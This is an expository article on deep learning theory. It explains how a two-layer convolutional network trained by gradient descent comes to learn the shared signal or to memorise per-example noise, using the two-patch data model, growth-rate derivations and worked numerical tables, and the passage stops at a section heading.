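# What a two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns first: signal, spurious features or noise

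## The problem and the background it needs

Feature-learning theory is the part of deep learning theory about what a neural network learns from its training data, and in what order. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Usually, more than one way of using the examples leads to the right answers. Suppose the examples are 100 photographs, half of cups and half of shoes, each with its own random background. A network can label all 100 correctly either by recognizing the object or by memorizing each background and its label. Both methods give zero training error, but only recognizing the object works on a new photograph. Memorizing does no better than chance there, because the new background matches nothing in the training set.

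Memorizing the training images is easy when the images are large. Suppose there are 100 of them, and 1,000 numbers describe each background. A rule that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results must give +1 for every cup and −1 for every shoe, which makes 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns. With random backgrounds, these equations almost always have infinitely many solutions, none of which uses the object. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from the observation that once the dimension exceeds the number of examples, a classifier built on the backgrounds alone can fit the training set perfectly and still do no better than chance on new data.

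Researchers call the object the signal, the part of the input that determines the label. The background is noise, the random part unrelated to the label, and fitting an example through its own noise is called memorisation. If most of the cups in the training data stood on a wooden table, the table would be a spurious feature, because it would correlate with the label without determining it. Nobody can say exactly which numbers in a real photograph belong to which part, so theorists build artificial data where they know the parts and prove what a small network does with it.

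### A two-layer network and gradient descent

The usual small network has two layers:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(⟨wᵣ, x⟩), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m neurons has a weight vector wᵣ of the same length, and the inner product ⟨wᵣ, x⟩ (multiply entry by entry, then add) is large when the input points in the same direction as the weights. The activation σ sets negative values to zero. It is usually the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), though some proofs use a power of it, max(0, z)^q. The second-layer weight aᵣ determines how much the neuron counts and for which class. Labels y are +1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of f(x). Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, train both layers of this network. Cao and colleagues train only the wᵣ and fix the second layer so that half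 the neurons count for each class.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The logistic loss of one example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right. It equals 0.69 at z = 0, falls to 0.05 at z = 3 and rises to 3.05 at z = −3. The training loss is the average over the n training examples, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step η in the direction that lowers it fastest. For one neuron, a step is

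wᵣ ← wᵣ + (η aᵣ / nm) Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ σ′(⟨wᵣ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ, where gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢ f(xᵢ))).

Much of the later theory builds on three properties of this update. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights can move only within the span of those inputs. The factor gᵢ is 0.5 for an example at z = 0 and about 0.05 for one at z = 3, so an example contributes less to the update once the network fits it. And σ′ is zero where a ReLU neuron is inactive, so an example changes the weights of only the neurons it activates.

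Training error is the share of training examples for which the network's output has the wrong sign. Test error is the probability of a wrong sign on a fresh example from the same source. With two equally common classes, guessing gives a test error of 50%. Test loss is the average logistic loss on fresh examples.

### Many solutions, and which one training reaches

In classical learning theory, the gap between training and test error is expected to be small because a model can express only a limited set of functions. An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made that explanation hard to maintain for neural networks. They trained Inception, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images.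 They then replaced every training label with a random one and changed nothing else. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, which is chance level.

They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The proof projects the inputs onto a line and places one neuron's threshold just before each of them. Each neuron can then correct the output at its point without changing the output at earlier points on the line. Fitting 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels this way requires 103,072 weights, and the Inception network had 1,649,402.

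So the size of the network cannot explain the 85.75%. The remaining candidates are the data and the particular solution that training reaches. Many weight settings fit the training data equally well, and implicit bias is the tendency of the training rule and its starting point to lead to some of them and not to others. For linear models, this bias is known exactly. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the two standard results. With squared loss, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started. With logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that leaves the widest margin between the classes.

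A second layer changes this. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a model in which each coefficient βᵢ of a linear rule is a difference of two squares, uᵢ² − vᵢ², with every u and v starting at the same value α. This is a two-layer network without an activation, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. If the only training example is x = (2, 1) with target 2, where the first coordinate is signal and the second is noise, then any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits it perfectly. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each u and v grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, and the coefficients end at βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν), where ν is the number that makes the fit exact. A new input (2, −1) tests these solutions, because it has the same signal and the opposite noise, so the right answer is still 2.

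| Starting size α | β₁ (signal) | β₂ (noise) | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.98 |

All four rows have zero training error. A large start gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which uses both coordinates, while a small start gives nearly the smallest sum of absolute values by putting almost all the weight on one. The small start favors one coordinate because growth compounds. From α = 0.01 the weights must grow by a large factor, and a coordinate that grows at twice the rate of the other has the square of its growth factor, here about 10,000 against 100.

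In larger problems, the difference determines whether learning is possible. Woodworth and colleagues show that when only r of d input coordinates matter, the small-start solution needs on the order of r·log d examples, while the large-start solution needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 1,000, that is roughly 35 examples compared with 1,000, up to constants.

A small start favours whatever grows fastest, which is not always the signal. If the training example is (2, 3) instead, the noise coordinate is the larger one, and α = 0.01 gives β = (0.035, 0.644). On the new input (2, −3), where the right answer is 2, this solution predicts −1.86. The large-start solution predicts −0.77, which is also wrong but closer.

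This bears on a dispute about what implicit bias explains. A common account holds that training prefers simple solutions and that simple solutions generalise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem links the low norm of one fitted model to good generalisation. Vardi is more optimistic, at least for linear predictors, where a wide margin does imply a bound on test error. But the width of the margin depends on the data, and Vardi grants that nobody knows how tight such bounds are for neural networks. The two-coordinate example supports the objection, because the same preference for sparse solutions helped in one case and hurt in the other. An explanation therefore needs assumptions about the data, which an explicit data model spells out.

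### The lazy regime and the feature-learning regime

The rows with large α are examples of lazy training, also called the kernel regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The weights barely move, so the neurons keep responding to the random directions they started with, and training only adjusts how the network combines these fixed features. In the feature-learning regime, the first-layer weights turn towards directions present in the data.

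A single neuron shows why the size of the starting weights determines whether the linear approximation holds during training. Let its output be a·w for an input of 1, start both weights at λ, and add a second neuron of opposite sign so that the total output starts at zero. The slope with respect to w is a = λ, so changing the output by 1 requires a movement of order 1/λ, or 1/λ² relative to the weight itself. At λ = 10 the weights change by about one percent and the slopes barely change, so the linear approximation holds. At λ = 0.1 the weights have to grow roughly tenfold, and the approximation fails. The change made by training is then much larger than the random starting weights, and it is built from the training inputs.

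Chizat and colleagues' general criterion multiplies the distance between the initial output and the target by the model's curvature, then divides by the square of the model's slope. Training is lazy when this ratio is far below 1. For a two-layer ReLU network whose output starts at zero, multiplying all initial weights by λ divides the ratio by λ². The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum. With 1/m, as in the formula above, very wide networks can still learn features, whereas with 1/√m they become lazy.

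In their experiments, a two-layer network learned from data generated by another network with three neurons. It reached nearly zero training loss from both small and large initial weights, but its neurons lined up with the three true directions only when the initial weights were small. In 100 dimensions, test loss rose as the initial weights grew. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-dimensional version with 200 neurons in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, varying only a multiplier on the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the neurons clustered around the true directions, and with a multiplier of 30 they hardly moved.

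Results on real images are similar but less clear. Chizat and colleagues found that a widened VGG-11, a standard image network, reached 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same network in the lazy regime reached 61.7%. But the lazy version reached only 61.0% on the training images, so much of the gap comes from its failure to fit the training data. Lazy training does not seem to explain the accuracy of such networks. Fixed features may still be useful, though. Other methods that use them scored 82% to 84%, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models happens close to the lazy regime.

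Lazy training is much easier to analyse than the other regime because it reduces to a linear problem. Exact answers are scarce outside lazy training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete description for ReLU models with one or two neurons on high-dimensional data, but *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) still describes the understanding of nonlinear networks as incomplete, particularly where they learn features. Most work on signal and noise instead starts from small weights, assumes a simple form for the data, and follows the weights step by step.

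### Benign and harmful overfitting

A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has overfitted in the classical sense. The overfitting is benign if the test error is still close to the best possible, and harmful if the test error stays above that by a constant. The best possible error need not be zero. If a tenth of all labels in both the training and test data are flipped at random, no classifier can get below 10%. Cao and colleagues trace the term to 2020 work on linear regression by Bartlett and co-authors. They proved that both outcomes occur in the same two-layer network outside the lazy regime. In both cases, gradient descent makes the training loss arbitrarily small. Whether the test loss also becomes small depends on the number of examples and the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

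A network's final error doesn't show the order in which it learned things, and here too an experiment came before the theory. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on image sets after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. They also trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. On real images, many of the same examples were classified correctly nearly every time. When random pixels replaced the images, accuracy varied between examples no more than chance would produce.

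They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. This may be because, in the gradient step, every correctly labelled cup or shoe pushes the weights the same way along the signal, while only one example pushes them along any given background. But one strong push can outweigh many weak ones, as in the (2, 3) example, so networks don't always learn in this order. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer network does so under stated conditions, fitting the correctly labelled examples first and some of the wrongly labelled ones later.

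Turning such an intuition into a theorem takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The theorist first chooses a data model, which fixes what counts as signal and how strong it is; Cao and colleagues, for instance, give each input one patch of signal and one of noise. The next step, and the longest, is to track how far the weights have moved along the signal and along each example's noise, until one of these amounts is large enough to fit the data. The test error follows from those amounts, since a new example shares the signal with the training set but has its own noise. It makes sense to add complications such as a spurious feature, flipped labels or a different training rule only after this, because each changes a growth rate already derived for the simple case. Finally, the theorist checks the prediction, first in a simulation that meets the theorem's assumptions and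 then on networks and data that do not.

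## Choosing a data model: signal, noise and how strong each is

Most of these analyses start from a model with two patches, one standing for the object and one for the background. Each patch is a list of d numbers, so an input has 2d numbers in all. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, an example arises as follows:

1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. One patch is the signal yμ, where μ is a fixed vector that all examples share.
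3. The other patch is a noise vector ξ, new for each example and independent of the label. It is Gaussian with variance σ_p² in every direction except that of μ, where it has no component.
4. The two patches come in random order.

If cups have the label +1, every cup contains +μ and every shoe contains −μ. The noise has covariance σ_p²(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²), so it is exactly orthogonal to μ. A classifier that uses μ can therefore achieve zero error on this data.

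The network applies the same weights to both patches and adds the results:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ [σ(⟨wᵣ, x₁⟩) + σ(⟨wᵣ, x₂⟩)], where aᵣ is +1 for half of the neurons and −1 for the other half.

Because of this sharing, the literature calls the network convolutional, and the order of the patches doesn't affect the output. The sharing also keeps each neuron's responses to signal and noise separate, because one of its two σ terms contains only signal and the other only noise. The proofs depend even more on this separation.

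The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise vector. With d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 20, it is 20/100 = 0.2. The SNR is also the typical size of an untrained neuron's response to the signal relative to its response to noise. If the neuron's starting weights are random with standard deviation σ₀, its inner product with the signal is typically about σ₀‖μ‖, and its inner product with a noise vector is about σ₀σ_p√d. At an SNR of 0.2, the neuron therefore typically responds five times as strongly to noise as to the signal. The network can still learn the signal because all n examples share it.

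### Where the model came from and what it idealises

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) used a precursor to this data model to study why networks often generalise better when training begins with large steps and shrinks them later, rather than to study benign overfitting. Its inputs also have two components, but both carry information about the label. A linear rule can separate the classes using the first component, but learning it takes many examples because the component is noisy. The second component lies along one of three nearly equal directions, of which the middle one means +1 and the outer two mean −1. No linear rule can separate these, but a network can memorise them from a few examples.

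In a simplified version of the setting, 60% of the examples contain both components, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. A network that memorises the second component early has little left to learn from the 60%, so it learns the first component only from the 20% that lack the second. The order of learning therefore affects the final test error. Later work kept this idea but changed the memorisable part. In this setting that part is still useful on new data, whereas in the two-patch model it is a noise vector that never occurs again.

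Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) introduced the patches in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, where they studied why averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks improves accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging ten copies of a standard image network raised test accuracy from about 71.7% to 76.9%. On artificial Gaussian inputs, which lack the structure of images, averaging didn't seem to help. They concluded that the explanation had to include some structure in the data, and they based that structure on images. In their example, a network's first layer divides a picture of 64 by 64 pixels into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each with 48 numbers because every pixel has three colour values. The useful features, such as the wheels or headlights of a car, appear on a few of these patches, and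 the rest are more or less irrelevant to the label.

Cao and colleagues reduced this to one signal and two patches. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) use the same model in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. They say that two is the minimum number of patches needed and that their results extend to more. They keep the noise orthogonal to the signal for simplicity. The setup remains common. For example, *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) uses it to study a privacy-preserving form of gradient descent.

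The model is severely simplified. All cups look identical, a shoe is the negative of a cup, and the background has no structure. But a network can still fit the training set in the same two ways as with the cup photographs.

### One direction out of d

The signal in this model is sparse because it fills only one patch and, within that patch, one direction out of 10,000. The entries of μ need not be mostly zero. In pixels, μ could be a full picture of a cup. But Gaussian noise looks the same after any rotation, so we can rotate the coordinates until μ lies along the first axis. With the numbers above, the signal patch is then (±20, 0, 0, …, 0), and the noise patch is a zero followed by 9,999 random entries of size about 1.

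Learning the signal is therefore easier than a low SNR suggests. The noise patch is five times as long as the signal patch, but its length is spread over almost all directions, with a typical size of only 1 in each. The signal has size 20 along its own direction, so the difficulty is in finding that direction from examples.

### Why each example has a nearly private direction

The squared length of a noise vector is a sum of about 10,000 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum is therefore about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141, so the length is 100 to within about one percent. The inner product of two different noise vectors is a sum of about 10,000 products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 100. That standard deviation is one percent of the squared length, so the angle between the two vectors is typically within about half a degree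 of a right angle.

Cao and colleagues prove a version that covers all pairs at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every noise vector has a squared length between half and one and a half times σ_p²d, and no inner product between two of them exceeds 2σ_p²√(d·log(4n²/δ)) in absolute value. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 780, less than 8% of the squared length. Moving the weights along one example's noise vector therefore changes the response to that example a lot and hardly affects the others, so the network can use that direction to store the example's label.

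A simple rule shows how. Add up all the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, to get v = Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ, and predict the sign of ⟨v, x₁⟩ + ⟨v, x₂⟩. The signal patch contributes nothing, because v is orthogonal to μ. For training example k, the noise patch gives

⟨v, ξₖ⟩ = yₖ‖ξₖ‖² + Σ_{i≠k} yᵢ⟨ξᵢ, ξₖ⟩.

With 100 examples, the first term is about 10,000 with the correct sign. The second is a sum of 99 terms of size 100 with random signs, so its size is about 1,000. It would have to be ten standard deviations from zero to cause an error, so the rule labels the whole training set correctly. On a new example, the large first term is missing, which leaves a random number of size 1,000. Its sign is independent of the label, so the test error is 50%.

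The simple sum works only when d is much larger than n. When d is only slightly larger than n, solving the equations from the cup-and-shoe example still gives a noise-only rule that fits every label but does no better than chance on new data.

Proofs about training usually assume a dimension d much larger than n. In the sum above, the 99 unwanted terms mostly cancel because their signs are random. During training, however, the weight on each noise vector depends on the noise vectors themselves, so this cancellation isn't guaranteed. The safe approach is to assume that every overlap has its largest likely size and that none of them cancel. With 99 terms of up to 780 each, the total could reach 77,000, far above the squared length of 10,000 that it needs to stay below. This worst-case total falls below the squared length only once d exceeds about 600,000. In general, this argument requires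 d to be at least of order n² times a logarithm.

The requirements vary a good deal between papers:

- Cao and colleagues, with activation exponent q = 3, need d of order m⁴n⁴ up to logarithms. For 10 neurons per class and 100 examples, that is 10¹².
- Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, handle the ordinary ReLU and need order n² with logarithmic factors. They also need d to exceed a multiple of n‖μ‖²/σ_p², again with a logarithm.
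- *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) brings this down to order n. Its proof uses the singular values of the noise, which measure how far the vectors line up as a group, instead of bounding each pair. The training data must still be linearly separable.

Even the last requirement is demanding, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each.

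### Choices that change the model

The basic model leaves out a lot, and an analyst can put some of it back. The table lists the common changes.

| Choice | Change to the data | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | Each label switches class with probability p | Mislabelled examples |
| Overlapping noise | ξ keeps its component along μ | Backgrounds that partly resemble the object |
| Several signals | Each class has two or more signal vectors, and some examples lack one | A car recognisable by its wheels or its headlights |
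| Class-dependent noise | The noise has a different distribution in each class | Unusual examples of a class that resemble one another |
| Spurious feature | A further patch agrees with the label most of the time | Cups that usually stand on a wooden table |
| XOR labels | The label depends on how two vectors combine | Tasks that no linear rule can solve |
| No patches | Signal and noise add up in a single vector, x = yμ + ξ | Data without a spatial layout |

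Each change takes away something that the simple proof relies on.

**Label flips** raise the best possible error from 0 to p and make the flipped examples push the weights the opposite way along μ from the rest. With 100 examples and p = 0.1, about 10 push against the other 90. The factor gᵢ from the gradient step scales each example's push, so the signal would stop growing if the factors of the flipped examples grew to nine times those of the rest. Kou and colleagues rule this out by proving that the loss falls at roughly the same rate on every example. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) had used a similar bound for a network without patches.

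Allowing **overlapping noise** complicates the analysis less. When the noise is orthogonal to μ, the change in ⟨w, μ⟩ during training equals the signal coefficient up to a sign; otherwise, memorised noise also contributes. Kou and colleagues, who allow the overlap, assume that ‖μ‖² is at least a large multiple of σ_p² log(n/δ), which keeps the overlap of each noise vector with μ well below ‖μ‖². In the running example, a typical overlap is 20, compared with ‖μ‖² = 400.

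With **several signals**, a network can fit most examples after learning only some of them, and the random initialization can decide which. The proof then has to track each signal separately. Allen-Zhu and Li make the task harder by adding a trace of other signals to every patch. With k classes, they use k² patches and traces of up to k^(−1.5), so for 100 classes, 10,000 traces of 0.001 can add up to 10, while the true signal may total only 1. A linear rule can't handle this, which is one reason they smooth the ReLU near zero, so that it shrinks small inputs much more than large ones.

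*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) models **class-dependent noise**. Xu and Chen point out that large networks rarely show the harmful overfitting that the standard theory predicts when noise is strong, and that experiments suggest memorising unusual examples can help. They attribute this mismatch to the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class. Their noise patch is instead A_y ζ, where ζ has independent random entries and the matrix A_y depends on the class, so memorised noise can be informative about new examples. The proof replaces the simple requirement on the dimension d with conditions on these matrices. One condition is that the trace of AᵢᵀAᵢ exceeds n‖AᵢᵀAⱼ‖_F by a logarithmic factor, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If every A is the identity, the trace is d and the norm is √d, which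 recovers the requirement that d be at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors.

**A spurious feature** adds a second direction that many examples share. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds each example from three patches in random order: a signal β_c·y·v_c, a spurious feature β_s·a·v_s and noise. Here v_c and v_s are orthogonal unit vectors, and a equals y with probability α > 0.5. The paper's real example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training backgrounds match the type of bird. The proof has to compare two growth rates, which depend on both strengths and on the size of the majority group, and the main theorem covers only early training. The noise has variance σ_p²/d per coordinate, so σ_p = 1 gives a noise vector of length about 1, compared with about 100 in the basic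 model with d = 10,000.

**XOR labels** rule out a linear solution. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) takes two orthogonal vectors a and b and gives the label +1 to the signals a + b and −a − b, and −1 to a − b and −a + b. An input x and its negative are then equally likely and have the same label. A linear rule changes its answer when the input changes sign, so it is right on one and wrong on the other, and its test error is exactly 50%. The proof is harder when a and b differ in length, because a + b and a − b are then not orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between them is (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²), or 0.6 if a is twice as long as b. The simpler of the paper's two results requires a cosine below 0.5. Beyond that, growth along one signal interferes with the other, and Meng, Zou and Cao had to develop a new technique.

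With **inputs without patches**, signal and noise no longer pass through the two separate σ terms. A neuron applies its activation to the sum y⟨w, μ⟩ + ⟨w, ξ⟩, so the noise in an example can switch off a ReLU neuron that points along the signal. Frei and colleagues avoid this with a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope is positive everywhere, so every example keeps updating every neuron. Their theorem holds for any number of neurons and allows an adversary to flip a small constant fraction of the labels. But it gives only an upper bound on the test error, which, as Cao and colleagues observe, can't show where overfitting becomes harmful.

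## Tracking signal and noise in the weights to see which grows first

Whether the two-patch network learns the signal or memorises the noise depends on how fast its weights grow along the signal and noise directions. To derive these growth rates, Cao and colleagues wrote each neuron's weight vector as its random starting value plus a multiple of the signal vector μ and a multiple of each training noise vector, then tracked how these multiples changed at each step.

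With an activation exponent q above 2, the network's output on a signal patch yμ and a noise patch ξ is

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ [σ(y⟨wᵣ, μ⟩) + σ(⟨wᵣ, ξ⟩)], with σ(z) = max(0, z)^q.

Of the network's 2m neurons, m have the fixed output weight aᵣ = +1 and m have aᵣ = −1. The numerical examples below use q = 3, so σ(z) = z³ and its slope is σ′(z) = 3z² for positive z. Most of the derivation follows from the fact that this slope approaches zero as z does, so a neuron that responds weakly to a patch also learns slowly from it.

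### What one gradient step adds to a neuron

The step depends on how yᵢf(xᵢ) changes with wᵣ. The signal patch contributes yᵢ · (aᵣ/m) σ′(yᵢ⟨wᵣ, μ⟩) · yᵢμ, where the two labels cancel because yᵢ² = 1. The noise patch contributes yᵢ · (aᵣ/m) σ′(⟨wᵣ, ξᵢ⟩) · ξᵢ, and there the label stays. Weighting each example by its factor gᵢ, as in the general update, gives

wᵣ ← wᵣ + (η/nm) Σᵢ gᵢ aᵣ σ′(yᵢ⟨wᵣ, μ⟩) μ + (η/nm) Σᵢ gᵢ aᵣ yᵢ σ′(⟨wᵣ, ξᵢ⟩) ξᵢ.

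Since the labels cancel in the signal term, cups and shoes never push a neuron in opposite directions along μ. Cups contain +μ and shoes contain −μ, so for a neuron with aᵣ = +1, raising its output on a cup and lowering its output on a shoe both move it towards +μ. In the noise term, an example pulls the neurons that count for its own class towards ξᵢ and pushes the others away from it.

Each step adds a multiple of μ and multiples of ξ₁, …, ξₙ, and nothing else. After any number of steps, a neuron therefore has the form

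wᵣ = wᵣ(0) + aᵣ γᵣ μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵣ,ᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition, where γᵣ is the neuron's signal coefficient and ρᵣ,ᵢ is its noise coefficient for training example i. All the coefficients start at zero. When d is larger than n, the vectors μ, ξ₁, …, ξₙ are linearly independent with probability 1, so the coefficients are unique. With d = 10,000, n = 100 and m = 10, the decomposition describes the changes in 200,000 weights with 2,020 coefficients.

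Dividing by the squared lengths puts the coefficients on the same scale as the neuron's responses. Since the start of training, ⟨wᵣ, μ⟩ has changed by exactly aᵣγᵣ, and ⟨wᵣ, ξᵢ⟩ has changed by ρᵣ,ᵢ plus a small amount from the overlaps between noise vectors.

Earlier proofs, including the one by Allen-Zhu and Li, tracked the inner products themselves, but the inner product with ξᵢ can rise and fall as the network memorises other examples. The coefficients are easier to handle because each moves in only one direction. The coefficient γᵣ never decreases, and ρᵣ,ᵢ never decreases if neuron r counts for the class of example i and never increases otherwise. A proof can therefore extend a result from one step to all later ones. For example, once a neuron has learned the signal, further training doesn't remove it.

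### The growth rate of each coefficient

Reading off the multiples of μ and ξᵢ in the gradient step gives the update rules:

γᵣ ← γᵣ + (η/nm) ‖μ‖² Σᵢ gᵢ σ′(yᵢ⟨wᵣ, μ⟩)

ρᵣ,ᵢ ← ρᵣ,ᵢ + aᵣyᵢ (η/nm) ‖ξᵢ‖² gᵢ σ′(⟨wᵣ, ξᵢ⟩)

The signal has an advantage because only the rule for γᵣ contains a sum over i. Each example has weight 1/n in the average loss. All n examples move the weights along μ, so their contributions add up, while only example i moves them along ξᵢ. For a single neuron, the sum contains only about half of the examples, because a neuron with a positive ⟨wᵣ, μ⟩ is active on the signal patch of cups and inactive on that of shoes, so only the cups change its signal coefficient.

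The squared length favours the noise whenever the SNR is below 1. Length enters twice because a longer patch makes the step longer, and the neuron's response to a given step is also proportional to the patch's length. The factor gᵢ favours neither signal nor noise at the start, because the output is near zero and gᵢ is close to 0.5 for every example. The slope σ′ depends on how strongly the neuron already responds, so growth compounds.

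In the running example, the noise vectors have length 100, the signal has length 20 and there are 100 examples. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀ = 0.0001, a neuron's response is typically 0.002 to the signal and 0.01 to a noise vector, and the activation function's slopes at those responses are 0.000012 and 0.0003. In units of η/nm, the first step adds 50 × 0.5 × 0.000012 × 400 = 0.12 to the signal coefficient and 0.5 × 0.0003 × 10,000 = 1.5 to the noise coefficient. Dividing these increases by the starting responses gives 60 for the signal and 150 for the noise, so the noise initially grows 2.5 times as fast relative to its starting response.

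Some neurons never learn the signal. If a neuron with aᵣ = +1 starts with a negative ⟨wᵣ, μ⟩, only the shoes activate it through the signal patch. They push it towards +μ, but the push fades as the inner product approaches zero. Something similar happens with noise when aᵣ has the opposite sign to the label of example i. The example pushes the neuron away from ξᵢ until ⟨wᵣ, ξᵢ⟩ is zero or negative, where the activation has zero slope and the push stops. This is why the negative noise coefficients stay small throughout training.

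### Stage one: growth from small starting values

The factors gᵢ depend on the output of the whole network, so the growth of each coefficient depends on the others. Cao and colleagues separate the coefficients by splitting training into two stages. In the first stage, all responses are still small, so every gᵢ stays between two positive constants and the coefficients hardly influence one another.

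Let x be the response of one neuron to the signal, or to one noise vector of its own class. With gᵢ = 0.5, half of the examples active on the signal, and small steps treated as continuous time, both responses follow the same equation:

x′ = a·x^(q−1), where a = ηq‖μ‖²/(4m) for the signal and a = ηqσ_p²d/(2nm) for the noise.

Dividing by x^(q−1) and integrating from the starting value x₀ gives

x^(−(q−2)) = x₀^(−(q−2)) − (q−2)·a·t.

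For q = 3 this is simply 1/x = 1/x₀ − at. The response barely changes for most of the time and then shoots up, reaching infinity in this idealised equation when the right-hand side hits zero. That happens at the escape time

T = 1/((q−2)·a·x₀^(q−2)).

For a small x₀, the response reaches 1 only slightly earlier. In the real network, growth then slows because the gᵢ fall, so the formula is useful only up to about that point.

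Inserting the typical starting responses, σ₀‖μ‖ for the signal and σ₀σ_p√d for the noise, gives

T_signal = 4m / (q(q−2) η σ₀^(q−2) ‖μ‖^q)

T_noise = 2nm / (q(q−2) η σ₀^(q−2) (σ_p√d)^q)

Each length appears with the power q: two factors come from the growth rate and q − 2 from the starting response. The number of examples appears only in the noise time, because adding examples reduces each one's share of the loss but leaves their combined push on the signal unchanged. In the ratio of the two times, the step size, the number of neurons and the initialisation scale σ₀ all cancel:

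T_noise / T_signal = n·SNR^q / 2.

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the signal escapes first when n·SNR^q is above 1, and the noise does when it is below 1. For q = 3 and n = 100, they escape at the same time at an SNR of about 0.215. At an SNR of 0.5 the signal is 12.5 times faster, and at 0.1 the noise is 10 times faster. Keeping the constant factor of 1/2 moves the boundary to an SNR of 0.27.

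The next table follows the equation until one of the two responses reaches 1. Only the length of the signal varies. The noise vectors have length 100, σ₀ is 0.0001, and both rates omit their constant factors. The noise response always starts at 0.01 and would reach 1 at time 0.99.

| SNR | n·SNR³ | Time for the signal to reach 1 | First to reach 1 | The other response at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
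| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.08 | signal | noise, up from 0.0100 to 0.0109 |
| 0.215 | 1.0 | 1.00 | noise, just | signal, up from 0.0022 to 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | noise | signal, up from 0.0020 to 0.0096 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.99 | noise | signal, up from 0.0010 to 0.0011 |

A moderate difference between the two growth times produces a large difference between the responses. At an SNR of 0.5, the noise response has grown by only 9% when the signal response has grown 200-fold. Just below the boundary, a drop in SNR from 0.215 to 0.2 reduces the final signal response from 0.22 to below 0.01. The running example has an SNR of 0.2, so it is close to the boundary, and about 125 training examples instead of 100 would make the two times equal. At an SNR of 0.1, equal times would require 1,000 training examples.

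Growth of this size also changes a neuron's direction. At an SNR of 0.5, the starting vector has length 0.01 and is within one degree of perpendicular to the signal. When the response reaches 1, the neuron's component along μ has length 0.02, and the angle has shrunk to about 27 degrees. This change in direction puts the network in the feature-learning regime.

The same compounding also widens differences between neurons. If two neurons' responses to the signal start at 0.01 and 0.005, the weaker response has only about doubled by the time the stronger reaches 1. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as a lottery at initialisation. In their setting with k classes, a neuron can learn a feature only if its starting response to that feature is close to the largest. With high probability, there are at most of order (log k)⁵ such neurons for each class.

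### From the equation to a proof

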